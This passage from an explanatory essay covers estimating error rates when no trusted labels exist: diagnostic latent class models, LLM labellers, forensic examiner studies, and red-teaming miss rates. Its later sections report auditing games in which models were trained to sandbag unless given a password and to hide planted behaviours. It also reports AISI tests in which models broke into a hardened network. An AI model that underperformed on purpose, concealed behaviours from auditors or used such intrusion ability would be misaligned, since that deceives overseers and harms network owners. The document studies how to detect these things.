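That last result comes from only eight items, which are far too few for reliable estimates. C flagged one of the three items that both A and B flagged, and two of the four that both passed. The algorithm therefore treats a flag from C as weak evidence that an item is sound, and this decides item 4. The algorithm can also reach different answers from different starting points, so Asselineau and colleagues fitted their models, which belong to the same family, from 100 random starts.

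### When the errors are not independent

Checkers often share errors because some items are hard for all of them. Every test is more likely to miss a mild infection, for example. Similar checkers can also fail for the same reason, as with the three campylobacter tests that use antibodies to detect the bacteria's proteins. A model that assumed the tests' errors were independent predicted that 34 samples would test positive on all five tests, but 41 did. When Asselineau and colleagues allowed those three tests to share errors, the model predicted 40.

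When several checkers tend to make the same mistakes, a model that ignores this can make an independent checker look less accurate than it is. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) simulated this problem in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*. Each of their 1,000 artificial datasets had 500 people and five tests: four similar blood tests and an independent culture test that was almost never positive in a healthy person. In one scenario, the blood tests tended to miss the same infected people. A model that assumed the tests' errors were independent then gave 95% intervals for culture's false-positive rate that contained the true value only 8% of the time. A likely reason is that when culture detected an infection that all four blood tests had missed, the model counted that correct result as a false positive.

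Treating culture as perfect was even worse, because the intervals for the blood tests' false-positive rates never contained the true value. Keddie and colleagues conclude that wrongly assuming independence is much better than wrongly assuming a perfect reference.

*Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026) simulated tests modelled on those for HIV, the parasitic disease visceral leishmaniasis and childhood tuberculosis, along with a more complex artificial case. Where assuming that the tests err independently biased the estimates, increasing the sample from 2,000 to 5,000 people left the bias almost unchanged. A log-linear model adds a term for each pair of tests that agree more than their accuracy explains. When it included the right pairs, the model greatly reduced the bias, and larger samples usually reduced it further.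 But with 2,000 people, it still overestimated the share of tuberculosis cases that culture detects by 7 to 13 percentage points.

Researchers seldom know which pairs of tests to include. Okkaoglu and colleagues included every pair, with a statistical penalty that pulls weak terms towards zero. This worked about as well as knowing the right pairs when tests shared errors only on infected people. In the artificial case, where tests shared errors on healthy people too, the calculation often failed to settle on an answer. With 5,000 people, it settled on one in only 43% to 59% of datasets.

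A model's fit to the data isn't a reliable guide to its accuracy either. In the HIV simulations, the independence model fitted the data badly but estimated the error rates without bias. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues also cite studies in which models with different kinds of dependence all fitted well but gave different error rates. Choosing between such models takes outside knowledge, such as which tests detect the same protein, or some trusted labels.

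### A weaker assumption for AI labels

Social scientists increasingly use several language models to label texts, and those models can share errors for reasons nobody has measured. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, propose a weaker assumption, which requires the models' errors to be independent only among texts with the same true label and similar observable features, such as length, language and style. If all the models often mislabel long, sarcastic texts, the method can estimate higher error rates for those texts.

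They also suggest grouping related models, for example GPT-4 with GPT-5, and Claude Opus with Claude Sonnet. Models in the same group may share errors in any way, but there must be at least three groups whose errors are independent of each other. With four or more labellers, the data can partly test the independence assumption, though passing the test doesn't prove it. As the table of designs shows, four labellers give 15 free counts for 9 unknowns, so a wrong statistical model may fail to fit. With only three labellers, there are as many unknowns as free counts, so the data can't test the assumption.

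Egami and Shin estimated how the tone of political advertisements differed between Facebook and television, using a simulation based on 12,973 advertisements in which the assumption held by design. With three labellers, their 95% intervals contained the true difference 94.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% for intervals based on majority votes. With 15 labellers, the majority-vote intervals contained it only 54% of the time.

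The method did worse on real data. Egami and Shin used three language models to label 1,412 online complaints in China and estimated how accusations of local wrongdoing affected whether officials reported a complaint to their superiors. Their intervals contained the result from expert labels in 86% of resamples, compared with 15% to 57% for intervals based on a single model's labels. A method that used 500 expert labels reached 98%. Two of the three labellers were GPT models, which belong in one group under the paper's own advice, so shared errors may explain part of the shortfall. Conditioning on text features also can't help if all the models have learned the same false fact and nothing in the text reveals it. When independence is in serious doubt, Egami and Shin recommend collecting at least a few expert labels.

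Disagreement between judges can prove that at least one of them makes errors, without any such assumption. If two judges give opposite yes-or-no verdicts on 30 of 100 items, one of them must be wrong each time, so at least one judge has an error rate of 15% or more. This argument requires every item to have a right answer. As Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) points out in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, agreement doesn't prove that the judges are accurate, because both may be making the same mistakes.

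### Questions without a single right answer

When experts disagree about a medical scan because some of them missed a tumour, using more careful raters would solve the problem. It would not help when experts all understand a joke but disagree about whether it is offensive because they have different standards.

A latent class model can't distinguish rater error from real disagreement between raters. Suppose six raters from one community find a set of jokes harmless and four from another find them offensive. A two-class model will probably treat the larger group's view as the truth and classify the other four raters as inaccurate.

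For such questions, people have to decide what the reference stands for. It could be the verdict of a particular authority, such as a court or the author of a content policy, or the range of opinion in a stated population. In the second case, the right answer for a joke might be that 60% of users would find it offensive.

The choice of measure can change which judge looks better. Suppose that, for each of 100 jokes, 60% of users would call it offensive. One AI judge calls all 100 offensive, so it always agrees with the majority. Another calls a random 60 offensive, so it agrees with the majority only 60% of the time. The first judge is better for predicting the majority's verdict on each joke, but the second is better for estimating how often users would take offence, because its share of "offensive" verdicts is the correct 60%, while the first judge's is 100%.

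Luke Guerdan and colleagues studied how to validate AI judges on questions with more than one reasonable answer in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), using 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models. Raters usually have to choose one answer even when they consider several reasonable, and people and AI models may make that choice differently. A judge selected by its agreement with these forced choices could perform up to 31% worse than one selected with the team's method, which lets raters mark every answer they find reasonable. These ratings also help explain disagreements, because they can show that two raters who prefer different answers each accept the other's, so neither has to be wrong.

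## Human experts as references

Trusted labels usually come from people. Experts make mistakes even on questions with a single right answer, so someone has to measure how often. Forensic examiners worked for decades without such measurements. They compare a mark from a crime scene, such as a fingerprint or the scratches on a bullet, with a mark from a known finger or gun, and tell a court whether the two have the same source. *Fingerprints*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, pointed out that hardly anyone had studied how often fingerprint examiners were wrong in practice.

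Some fingerprint experts claimed they were never wrong. According to *Certainty & Uncertainty in Reporting Fingerprint Evidence*, a 1985 FBI manual called fingerprinting infallible, and in 2003 the head of the FBI's fingerprint unit said on television that the probability of error was 0%. A few months later, the FBI had to admit that its top examiners had matched a print from the 2004 Madrid train bombings to the wrong person.

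*Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by PCAST, the US president's council of science advisers, rejected claims of zero error because every comparison method has some errors. Its standard, called foundational validity, requires empirical studies showing that a method is repeatable (the same examiner reaches the same answer again), reproducible (different examiners reach the same answer) and accurate, at measured levels that suit its intended use. Experience, certification and agreement within the profession can't replace those studies.

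### Testing examiners as black boxes

A chemist can check each step of an assay separately, but a firearms examiner decides by eye whether two bullets are similar enough, and nobody can inspect that step. PCAST therefore asked for black-box studies, which measure only how often examiners are right, not how they reach their answers. The researchers fire the bullets or collect the fingerprints themselves, so they know the source of each one, but the examiners don't. The examiners answer "identification" (same source), "exclusion" (different sources) or "inconclusive". A false positive is an identification of marks from different sources, and a false negative is an exclusion of marks from the same source. When the claim being checked is that two marks match, these errors are false acceptances and false rejections, respectively.

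Monson, Smith and Peters (2022), in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, tested 173 American examiners on 8,640 comparisons, half of bullets and half of cartridge cases. To make the task hard, they used steel ammunition, which guns mark less clearly, and mostly chose guns whose parts were made one after another. Only about a third of the comparisons were true matches. The estimated false positive rates were 0.66% for bullets and 0.93% for cartridge cases, and the false negative rates were 2.87% and 1.87%.

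Examiners varied widely around those averages. Ten of the 173 made all 20 false positives on bullets. Two of the ten made four each, wrongly matching about a fifth of the nonmatching bullets they judged. Neither type of training nor years of experience predicted who would make errors. The other 163 may also be prone to false positives, because each examiner judged only about 16 nonmatching bullets. Someone with a true false positive rate of 17% would have a 5% chance of judging 16 without a mistake. A court needs to know the error rate of the examiner who is testifying, and a study of this size can't provide it.

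The newest large fingerprint study found the same pattern. In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025) gave 156 examiners 100 pairs of prints each, 20 from the same finger and 80 from different fingers. The known prints came from searches of the FBI's database, which is large enough to contain very similar prints from different people.

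| Answer | Same finger | Different fingers |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 62.6% | 0.2% |
| Exclusion | 4.2% | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| No value (print too poor to compare) | 15.8% | 17.2% |

One examiner made most of the false identifications. If half of all compared pairs come from the same finger, the rates in the table imply that about 0.3% of identifications are wrong. If only 1 pair in 100 does, as might happen when examiners check a long list of database candidates, about 24% are wrong.

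Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, gave 72 examiners 25 pairs of fingerprints that they had already judged about seven months earlier, without telling them so. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions, and most of the changed answers became "inconclusive". They repeated none of their four false identifications, but 30% of their false exclusions. Other examiners reproduced 15% of the false exclusions and none of the false identifications. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a second, independent examiner would catch most false identifications and miss more of the false exclusions.

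### How to count "inconclusive"

An examiner who answers "inconclusive" makes no claim about the source, so researchers have to decide how to score the answer. *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* (Luby and Kadane, 2025) sets out four rules for scoring it. The table shows these rules applied to the bullet comparisons of Monson and colleagues. Examiners in those comparisons answered "inconclusive" for 1,861 of 2,842 nonmatching sets and 288 of 1,405 matching ones.

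| Scoring of inconclusive answers | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| Left out | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| Half an error | 33% | 13% |
| Error | 66% | 23% |

Published error rates generally follow the first rule, which gives the lowest figures. Under that rule, an examiner who answered "inconclusive" every time would have an error rate of zero.

The error rate of handwriting examiners is disputed because it depends on which answers are counted. In one study, 86 examiners made 3,713 decisions about samples by different writers, and in 114 of them (3.1%) they said the same person had definitely written both. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, leaves out the inconclusive answers, which raises the rate to 3.6%. He then adds 147 answers of "probably the same writer", because jurors give these about as much weight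 as definite ones, and gets 8.2%. Among examiners who completed every comparison assigned to them, the rate is 9.1%.

Luby and Kadane try to work out how many inconclusive answers are due to the examiners and how many to the items. Imagine two studies in which a quarter of the answers are inconclusive. In the first, two of eight examiners answer "inconclusive" every time and the others never do. In the second, all the examiners answer "inconclusive" on the same one of four items. The examiners seem responsible in the first study and the item in the second. For real data, which fall in between, Luby and Kadane calculate each examiner's share of inconclusive answers and each item's share, and compare how much the two vary:

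share due to examiners = variance between examiners / (variance between examiners + variance between items)

In a 2011 fingerprint study, this share was 6.5% for pairs from the same finger and 15.5% for pairs from different fingers. For bullets, it was 53% for matching sets and 74% for nonmatching sets, though the 74% covers only examiners who were willing to exclude a gun based on fine marks, which some laboratories don't allow. Fingerprint examiners mostly gave up on the same pairs, whereas firearms examiners disagreed about when to give up. This may partly be because the fingerprint pairs varied more in quality. The formula also can't detect excessive caution that all examiners share. If everyone gives up on a pair that has enough detail for a decision, examiners don't differ, and the formula attributes every inconclusive answer to the pair.

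An inconclusive answer is also evidence about whether two samples match. Examiners gave one for 65% of the nonmatching bullets but only 20% of the matching ones, so a court that hears "inconclusive" should become less confident that the gun fired the bullet. In the 2011 fingerprint data, inconclusive answers were instead 2.2 times as likely for pairs from the same finger as for pairs from different fingers. Researchers who publish the full counts, as Monson and colleagues did, let readers choose the rule for treating inconclusive answers that fits their purpose.

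### Missing answers and volunteers

Many forensic examiners don't finish the comparisons they agree to do. Khan and Carriquiry (2023), in *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies*, reanalysed a study of palm prints. In the false positive calculation, 44% of the participants had given no answers, and the rest had left out 37% of their assigned items. If people skip the comparisons they would have got wrong, the measured error rate is too low. In their models, a reported rate of 0.4% could be at least 8.4%, or over 28% if inconclusive answers also count as missing.

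These results depend on assumptions about how examiners would have answered the comparisons they skipped. When 37% of answers are missing, an error rate of 0.4% rises to 8.4% only if examiners would have been wrong on about 22% of the skipped comparisons. That is possible, but the published data can't confirm it. The models give good reason to doubt the 0.4% rate, but they are a poor basis for estimating a new one.

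A better study design can reduce the problem. To and Cuellar (2026) explain in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* that examiners in the newest fingerprint study could not skip or reorder pairs. That study received 14,224 responses, about 91% of those assigned, and its data are public.

Most participants in these studies are volunteers who know they are taking a test. In the firearms study, 256 examiners expressed interest and 173 took part. Weaker examiners may stay away, and those who take part may be more careful than usual, which would make the measured error rates too low. On the other hand, Monson and colleagues argue that the test bullets were harder to compare than most real evidence, and they asked examiners not to use their laboratories' normal quality checks. They rejected a fully blind study because it could have mixed test bullets with real evidence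 and research rules required the examiners' informed consent.

Firearms examiners had a much higher error rate in a 2023 commercial test described in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026). They compared four bullets with bullets from a known gun, which had fired none of the four. Three of the four came from a single other gun, and 19.2% of the answers about those three were false identifications. But every examiner compared bullets from the same two guns, so the figure measures how often examiners confuse one difficult pair, not how often they err in casework generally. The false identifications also weren't independent, since about 22% of the examiners made all 161 of them, an average of between two and three each.

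A committee of the examiners' professional association found that the test provider hadn't mixed up the samples. Some examiners had assumed that at least one bullet must match. One wrongly believed that the laboratory no longer allowed inconclusive answers, and so picked the nearest definite one. The provider had accepted "elimination" as correct because it was true, and "inconclusive" because it was the most common answer.

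### What examiners know about the case

Real cases create expectations too. Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, distinguishes information that helps an examiner interpret a mark, such as the fact that a fingerprint came from a curved surface, from information that doesn't, such as a suspect's confession. A confession doesn't change how similar two prints from the same finger look, but an examiner who hears about it may require less similarity to make an identification.

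Thompson estimates the effect with a model fitted to fingerprint data, in which the similarity of prints from different fingers follows a normal distribution. Examiners in the original study declared a match when the similarity was at least 2.97 standard deviations above the mean. At that threshold, an identification was about 500 times as likely for prints from the same finger as for prints from different fingers. Lowering the threshold to 2.75 standard deviations cuts this ratio to about 250, and lowering it to 2 cuts it to about 39. True matches also increase as the threshold falls, but false ones increase much faster, reaching 2.2% of the pairs from different fingers at a threshold of 2.

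A fingerprint examiner who relies on a confession might still be right more often, since most confessions are presumably true. But the jury hears about the confession and the match as if they were separate pieces of evidence, although the examiner partly based the match on the confession. If the confession is false, both are likely to be wrong. Thompson calls this the criminalist's paradox, because a more accurate examiner can make the verdict less accurate.

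Knowing the first examiner's conclusion can influence a second examiner who is asked to verify it. Scurich and Albright cite the only study of verification in firearms casework, in which the odds of disagreement were five times as high when the second examiner didn't know the first one's answer. If informed examiners disagreed in 2% of cases, for example, blind ones would disagree in about 9%. The study shows that the informed examiners weren't giving independent opinions, but not that the blind ones were right more often, because nobody knew the true source in those cases. Scurich and Albright add that heavy caseloads and tight deadlines can lead examiners to assume a match instead of looking for reasons against it.

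### How much testing is enough

PCAST accepted fingerprint comparison as foundationally valid, provided that examiners tell courts about its limitations. In *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity*, Quigley-McBride and Blackall (2025) object that this conclusion rested on only two black-box studies, and argue that foundational validity is a matter of degree. They agree that fingerprint examiners can be very accurate. But the profession has no standard method, so the studies measured a mixture of personal strategies, and nobody can tell which strategies work.

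Quigley-McBride and Blackall compare fingerprints with eyewitness evidence. Even under recommended procedures, about a third of real witnesses pick someone from the line-up whom the police know to be innocent. But researchers have spent decades testing line-up procedures, and they know which ones reduce mistakes and under what conditions. By their standard, eyewitness evidence therefore has the better-established method, even though it is less accurate than fingerprint evidence.

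If a laboratory has recently tested its own examiners on typical prints, the measured error rates may be all it needs. To apply those rates to other examiners or to worse prints, it also has to know what examiners' accuracy depends on, which a black-box study isn't designed to find out.

### Agreement corrected for chance

When nobody knows the right answers, researchers often report how well experts agree. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Suppose two experts review the same 1,000 AI outputs, of which 100 are faulty. Each expert catches 90% of the faulty outputs and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones, and their errors are independent.

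| | Second expert flags | Second expert passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert flags | 83 | 52 | 135 |
| First expert passes | 52 | 813 | 865 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

They agree on 896 outputs, or 89.6%. But two people who each flagged a random 13.5% of the outputs would agree on 0.135² + 0.865² = 76.6% of them. Cohen's kappa (κ) is the share of the remaining possible agreement that the experts achieve:

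κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.896 − 0.766) / (1 − 0.766) = 0.56

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It also depends on the base rate of faults. If half of the outputs were faulty, the same two experts would have a kappa of 0.72, so a higher kappa in one study doesn't necessarily mean that its experts were better.

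A high kappa, like high uncorrected agreement, doesn't prove that the experts are right. If the second expert made exactly the same mistakes as the first, kappa would rise from 0.56 to 1.

### Experts who check AI output

Researchers can measure reviewers' accuracy more directly by planting errors and counting how many they catch. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) did this with an AI judge in which three agents grade teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first graded 12 videos on their own. They then saw the AI judge's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each score, and could change their own. The researchers had altered some of the AI scores by at least two points. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong, but didn't mention the planted errors.

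The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct scores. They caught 29% of the two-point errors, 41% of the three-point errors and only 55% of the four-point errors, which turn the highest mark into the lowest or the reverse.

If 5% of an AI judge's scores were wrong and experts checked them this well, only about 19% of the experts' objections would be justified. Of the scores they accepted, 3.2% would still be wrong, not much better than the original 5%. Real errors could be even harder to catch. Dong and colleagues counted only planted errors that the experts could verify from the video, while many real errors require outside knowledge. The researchers also altered 34 of the 120 scores, and people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

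The experts changed their own score in 21% of the cases with a planted error, and only about 17% of those changes moved towards the false score, so they weren't simply copying the AI judge. It probably helped that they had graded the videos before seeing the AI scores, a protection that reviewers who see the AI's verdict first don't have.

After the experts saw the AI scores, their agreement rose from 0.38 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two raters. Dong and colleagues regard this as independent evidence that the AI judge helps experts grade more consistently, but 12 people who have all seen the same scores are likely to move closer together whether or not those scores are right. The experts' average error also fell, from 0.87 to 0.73 points, though the researcher who set the correct scores had read the AI's comments. Measured against references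 based only on the experts' blind scores, the error fell by just 0.05 to 0.10 points.

In one case the AI judge detected a mistake that all 12 experts missed. A video about meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, said that the cell copies its DNA during the first stage of division, but it does so beforehand. In blind grading, every expert accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they didn't know enough biology to judge it. A majority vote would have produced a wrong label, and that label would have looked especially trustworthy because the experts were unanimous.

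## Human red teams and what it means when they find nothing

A red team has to invent its own test cases, whereas the teachers in Dong and colleagues' study graded videos that someone else had chosen. Its members try something, watch how the system reacts and use what they learn to choose the next attempt. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), teams that test AI systems typically work in a controlled environment and with the developer's help. They produce a list of failures instead of a verdict on every item, so nobody can calculate an error rate from the results.

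### Why one confirmed failure is strong evidence

When a red team finds an input that makes a chatbot give dangerous instructions, other people can check the finding by entering the same input, so they don't need to trust the team's skill or judgment. Developers can also store the input and try it on later models. OpenAI did this when it tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safety rules) from earlier testing.

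Confirming an attack takes care because chatbots choose their words partly at random. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 tries, but someone who tries it once to confirm it will almost certainly see it fail. False alarms also add up in a large search, as they do for any checker when real faults are rare. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore measures how often failures recur in independent trials and has experts audit a sample to estimate how many are false alarms.

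When a red team finds nothing, there is no successful attack for others to rerun. The system may be sound, or the team may have missed a flaw. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that finding no risks doesn't mean the risks are low, because bugs often escape detection, particularly when teams have limited access or resources.

### What a team's miss rate depends on

A red team's miss rate is the share of a system's flaws that the team fails to find, which corresponds to an ordinary checker's false acceptance rate. The same people can have very different miss rates in different exercises. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found wide variation in the conditions that could affect the miss rate.

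| Condition | Range in practice | What a team at the low end could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Lay people to licensed professionals and security specialists | Subtly wrong medical advice |
| Time | Thirty minutes to two weeks | Failures that take many steps to reach |
| Access | A chat window to a direct connection to a working AI agent | Harmful actions, as opposed to harmful text |
| Definition of harm | None to a detailed list with criteria | Harms that nobody on the team thinks of |

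Knowledge of the system matters too. A tester who knows that a company's assistant can read its users' email will try things that wouldn't occur to someone who sees only the chat window.

Even the wording of the instructions can change the result. Feffer and colleagues took five sets of instructions from real exercises and rewrote each for three types of harm at three levels of detail. They gave the resulting 45 versions to the same AI attacker, which made 100 attacks with each version on each of five models. More attacks succeeded when the instructions named a broad area of harm or one very specific harm than when they named something in between. Instructions with examples also led to more successful attacks, while those that defined harm explicitly led to fewer. But the study didn't vary examples and definitions separately, so something else in the original texts may explain those differences.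 People may also respond to wording differently from an AI attacker.

Someone has to set the rule for what counts as a failure. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that most studies of jailbreaks equate safety with refusing harmful requests. By that rule, a chatbot fails if it agrees to a dangerous request, even if the instructions it gives are made up and useless. A stricter or looser rule can change the number of failures even when the system stays the same, so it matters whether the developer sets the rule.

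### The zero-failure bound

A series of trials without a failure does limit the failure rate if the trials are random. Suppose a system fails in a share *p* of its uses, and a tester draws *n* uses independently and at random. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

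The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p* when *p* is small. No failures in 100 trials gives a limit of 3%, and none in 3,000 gives 0.1%. If people used a system a million times a day, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 failures a day.

A red team can't use this bound, because its attempts aren't random draws from future use. After 3,000 unsuccessful attacks, the true failure rate might be far below 0.1%, since most users aren't attacking the system, or it might be higher, if ordinary users often do something the team never thought of. The attempts also aren't independent, since 3,000 rewordings of one idea test little more than that idea. An attacker who finds a working method can use it every time, so one discovery can raise the failure rate under attack from almost zero to almost 100%.

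Chouldechova and colleagues argue that an attack success rate is meaningful only if researchers specify which attack goals they are sampling, under what conditions, and what counts as success. If a program drew attacks at random from a fixed collection, the bound on the success rate would apply only to that collection.

The same arithmetic can measure a checker's miss rate on controls, which are known-bad items drawn at random from the kinds of fault that matter. A checker with a 1% miss rate has a 4.95% chance (0.99²⁹⁹) of catching all of 299 controls. Catching all 299 therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 1%. If the checker misses one, the same claim requires 473 items in total.

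This works for an assay, an AI judge or a group of people. For a red team, though, each control is a whole system with a known flaw, and preparing 299 of them would be a huge job. A team that found the flaw in all five systems it was given would only have shown that its miss rate is below 45%.

### Planting flaws for the team to find

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested auditors by training a hidden objective into a language model and having teams look for it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test, and added models without the flaw as decoys. One team trained two models to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The models did much better with the password, which proved that they still had the ability. The team also prepared three decoys and gave models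 distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

A group of three or four auditors then spent 160 person-hours on the five models. They could question the models and examine their internal calculations, but not train them. They identified only one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly accused all three sound models of sandbagging.

The auditors got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbaggers' full performance, and the auditors found the one they had missed. But the training sometimes also improved sound models, and the auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly. They would have scored the same by calling every model a sandbagger, and without the decoys, the number of false alarms would have gone unnoticed.

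Taylor and colleagues caution that one group of auditors and ten models, including five from a practice game, are too few to estimate a detection rate. The planted flaws may also have been harder to find than accidental ones, because people had designed them to fool the auditors.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used enough models to measure how often an auditor succeeds. It used 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and each trained not to admit to it. The auditor, an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses, any one of which could count as a success.

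The agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of its runs when it had only a chat interface. The best additional tool, which had another AI model write varied texts for the target to continue, raised that to 58.0%. More access didn't always help, since a tool that altered the target's internal calculations to make it more honest lowered the rate to 22.3%.

The agent's success varied widely around the averages, depending on the flaw. Using chat alone, it found a behaviour related to animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in 17 of 64. When it could also read conversations collected by Petri, another auditing program, it found the animal welfare behaviour in 37 runs and the deference in 41.

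The way the researchers planted a behaviour also mattered. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but it brought almost no improvement on models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. The miss rate on planted flaws is therefore a poor guide to the miss rate on natural flaws that arise in a different way. Because every model had a planted behaviour and the agent knew it was looking for one, these figures also don't show how often it would raise a false alarm about a sound model.

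### Estimating missed flaws from two teams

Planting flaws isn't always practical, but two teams that search the same system separately can provide an estimate of what both have missed. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found 10 of the first team's 20, so it seems to catch about half of all flaws. Its own 15 flaws would then be about half of the total:

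estimated total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the teams found 25 different flaws, so about five remain. This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate, which ecologists use to count fish by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. The estimate is imprecise with such small numbers. A standard version of the formula gives a 95% interval of about 23 to 36 flaws in total, though the total can't be lower than the 25 already found.

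The calculation assumes that one team is equally likely to find a flaw whether or not the other team found it. Suppose the system also has 30 obscure flaws that neither team could have found. The two lists would be the same, but the true total would be 60 and the teams would have missed 35. Teams with similar training tend to look in the same places, so the estimate is often too low. If the teams divide the work, few flaws will appear on both lists and the estimate will be too high.

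People also have to decide whether two reports describe the same flaw. If they match 12 pairs instead of 10, the estimated number of undiscovered flaws falls from five to two. If they match only eight, it rises to ten or eleven.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested this kind of estimate by using incomplete logs to estimate how many actions AI agents had taken, when the true number was known. Two of the logs passed through relays that the experiment shut down at the same time, so both tended to lose the same actions. When the estimate used only those two logs, its 95% interval contained the true number in 10 of 277 runs. Adding a record of what the agents had changed by the end of the session raised this to 269 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of problems with their data.

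The method can fail without warning. In one of Theodoro's simulations, the logs lost actions 20% more often when the final record couldn't show them. The intervals barely widened, but they contained the true number only 19% of the time. This suggests pairing red teams that work in different ways, such as one that attacks through the chat window and one that reads the code.

### The curve of discoveries

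A single team can plot how many different flaws it has found against the hours it has worked. Suppose it finds 16 in the first week, eight in the second and four in the third. If the weekly number keeps halving, the team will eventually find four more, for a total of 32.

Red teams can use repeated discoveries to estimate how likely they are to find a new flaw. If eight flaws have each turned up only once in 100 successful attacks, the next successful attack has roughly an 8% chance of revealing a new one. The statistician I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's.

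Both calculations assume that the team keeps searching in the same way. Another 20 flaws, each with a 1% chance of being found in any given week, would have added only 0.6 discoveries on average over three weeks, too few to change the shape of the curve. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) notes that people often don't know how to look for failures that emerge only in rare situations.

A new method can also find failures after a red team has stopped finding new ones. The first prompts from Feffer and colleagues' AI attacker did not work, so the researchers used a program that repeatedly refined each prompt. A team that had stopped after the first prompts would have reported no failures.

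According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), AI red teaming in practice aims mainly for coverage, a comprehensive view of the harms a system could cause. Coverage is easier to report than a miss rate, but it can mislead. A team that finds one flaw in each of six categories has covered all six, even if it has missed a hundred other flaws.

### A hacking test with no planted way in

Chemists don't trust a negative result from an assay until a positive control has given a signal. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, used to build a positive control into its hacking tests, in which a model tries to break into a simulated company network. AISI deliberately left a weak route into its earlier networks, so a model that failed had missed a real way in.

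AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes its hardest network, which has stronger defences and no planted route. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Those failures alone could mean that the network had no way in or that Sol wasn't good enough to find one. But GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 of its completed runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra on all 12. There was a way in, so Sol's failures didn't show that the network was secure.

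The zero-failure bound also gives a minimum success rate here, because the runs were repeated trials of the same task. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so its success rate on this network, under these conditions, is at least 78% with 95% confidence.

A time limit could have hidden that ability. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives a median time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so all 12 of its successful runs would have failed under a five-hour limit. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's view that Sol, too, might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different prompts.

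The models had several advantages over a real attacker. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, and nobody was monitoring the network or responding to the attack. Zorz (2026) adds in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The test therefore doesn't show whether they could have broken in from the planned starting position. AISI intends to test attacks from outside and inside the network separately in its next version.

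AISI had spent five months on the network and expected it to hold for much longer. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre had also helped review the design. Careful work by experts was not enough to predict the test's outcome.

### Human and automated red teams

Large AI companies now use both people and automated attackers to test their systems. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's red team says that the growing number and variety of products made fully manual testing impractical. The team built a program called PyRIT and says it helped them find serious flaws faster and cover more types of risk. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a system in which some Gemini models attack others and a third group judges the results. Google reports that this greatly shortened the time between finding a problem and fixing it. Both companies are describing their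 own tools. Google's attackers, targets and judges also come from the same family of models, so they may share blind spots.

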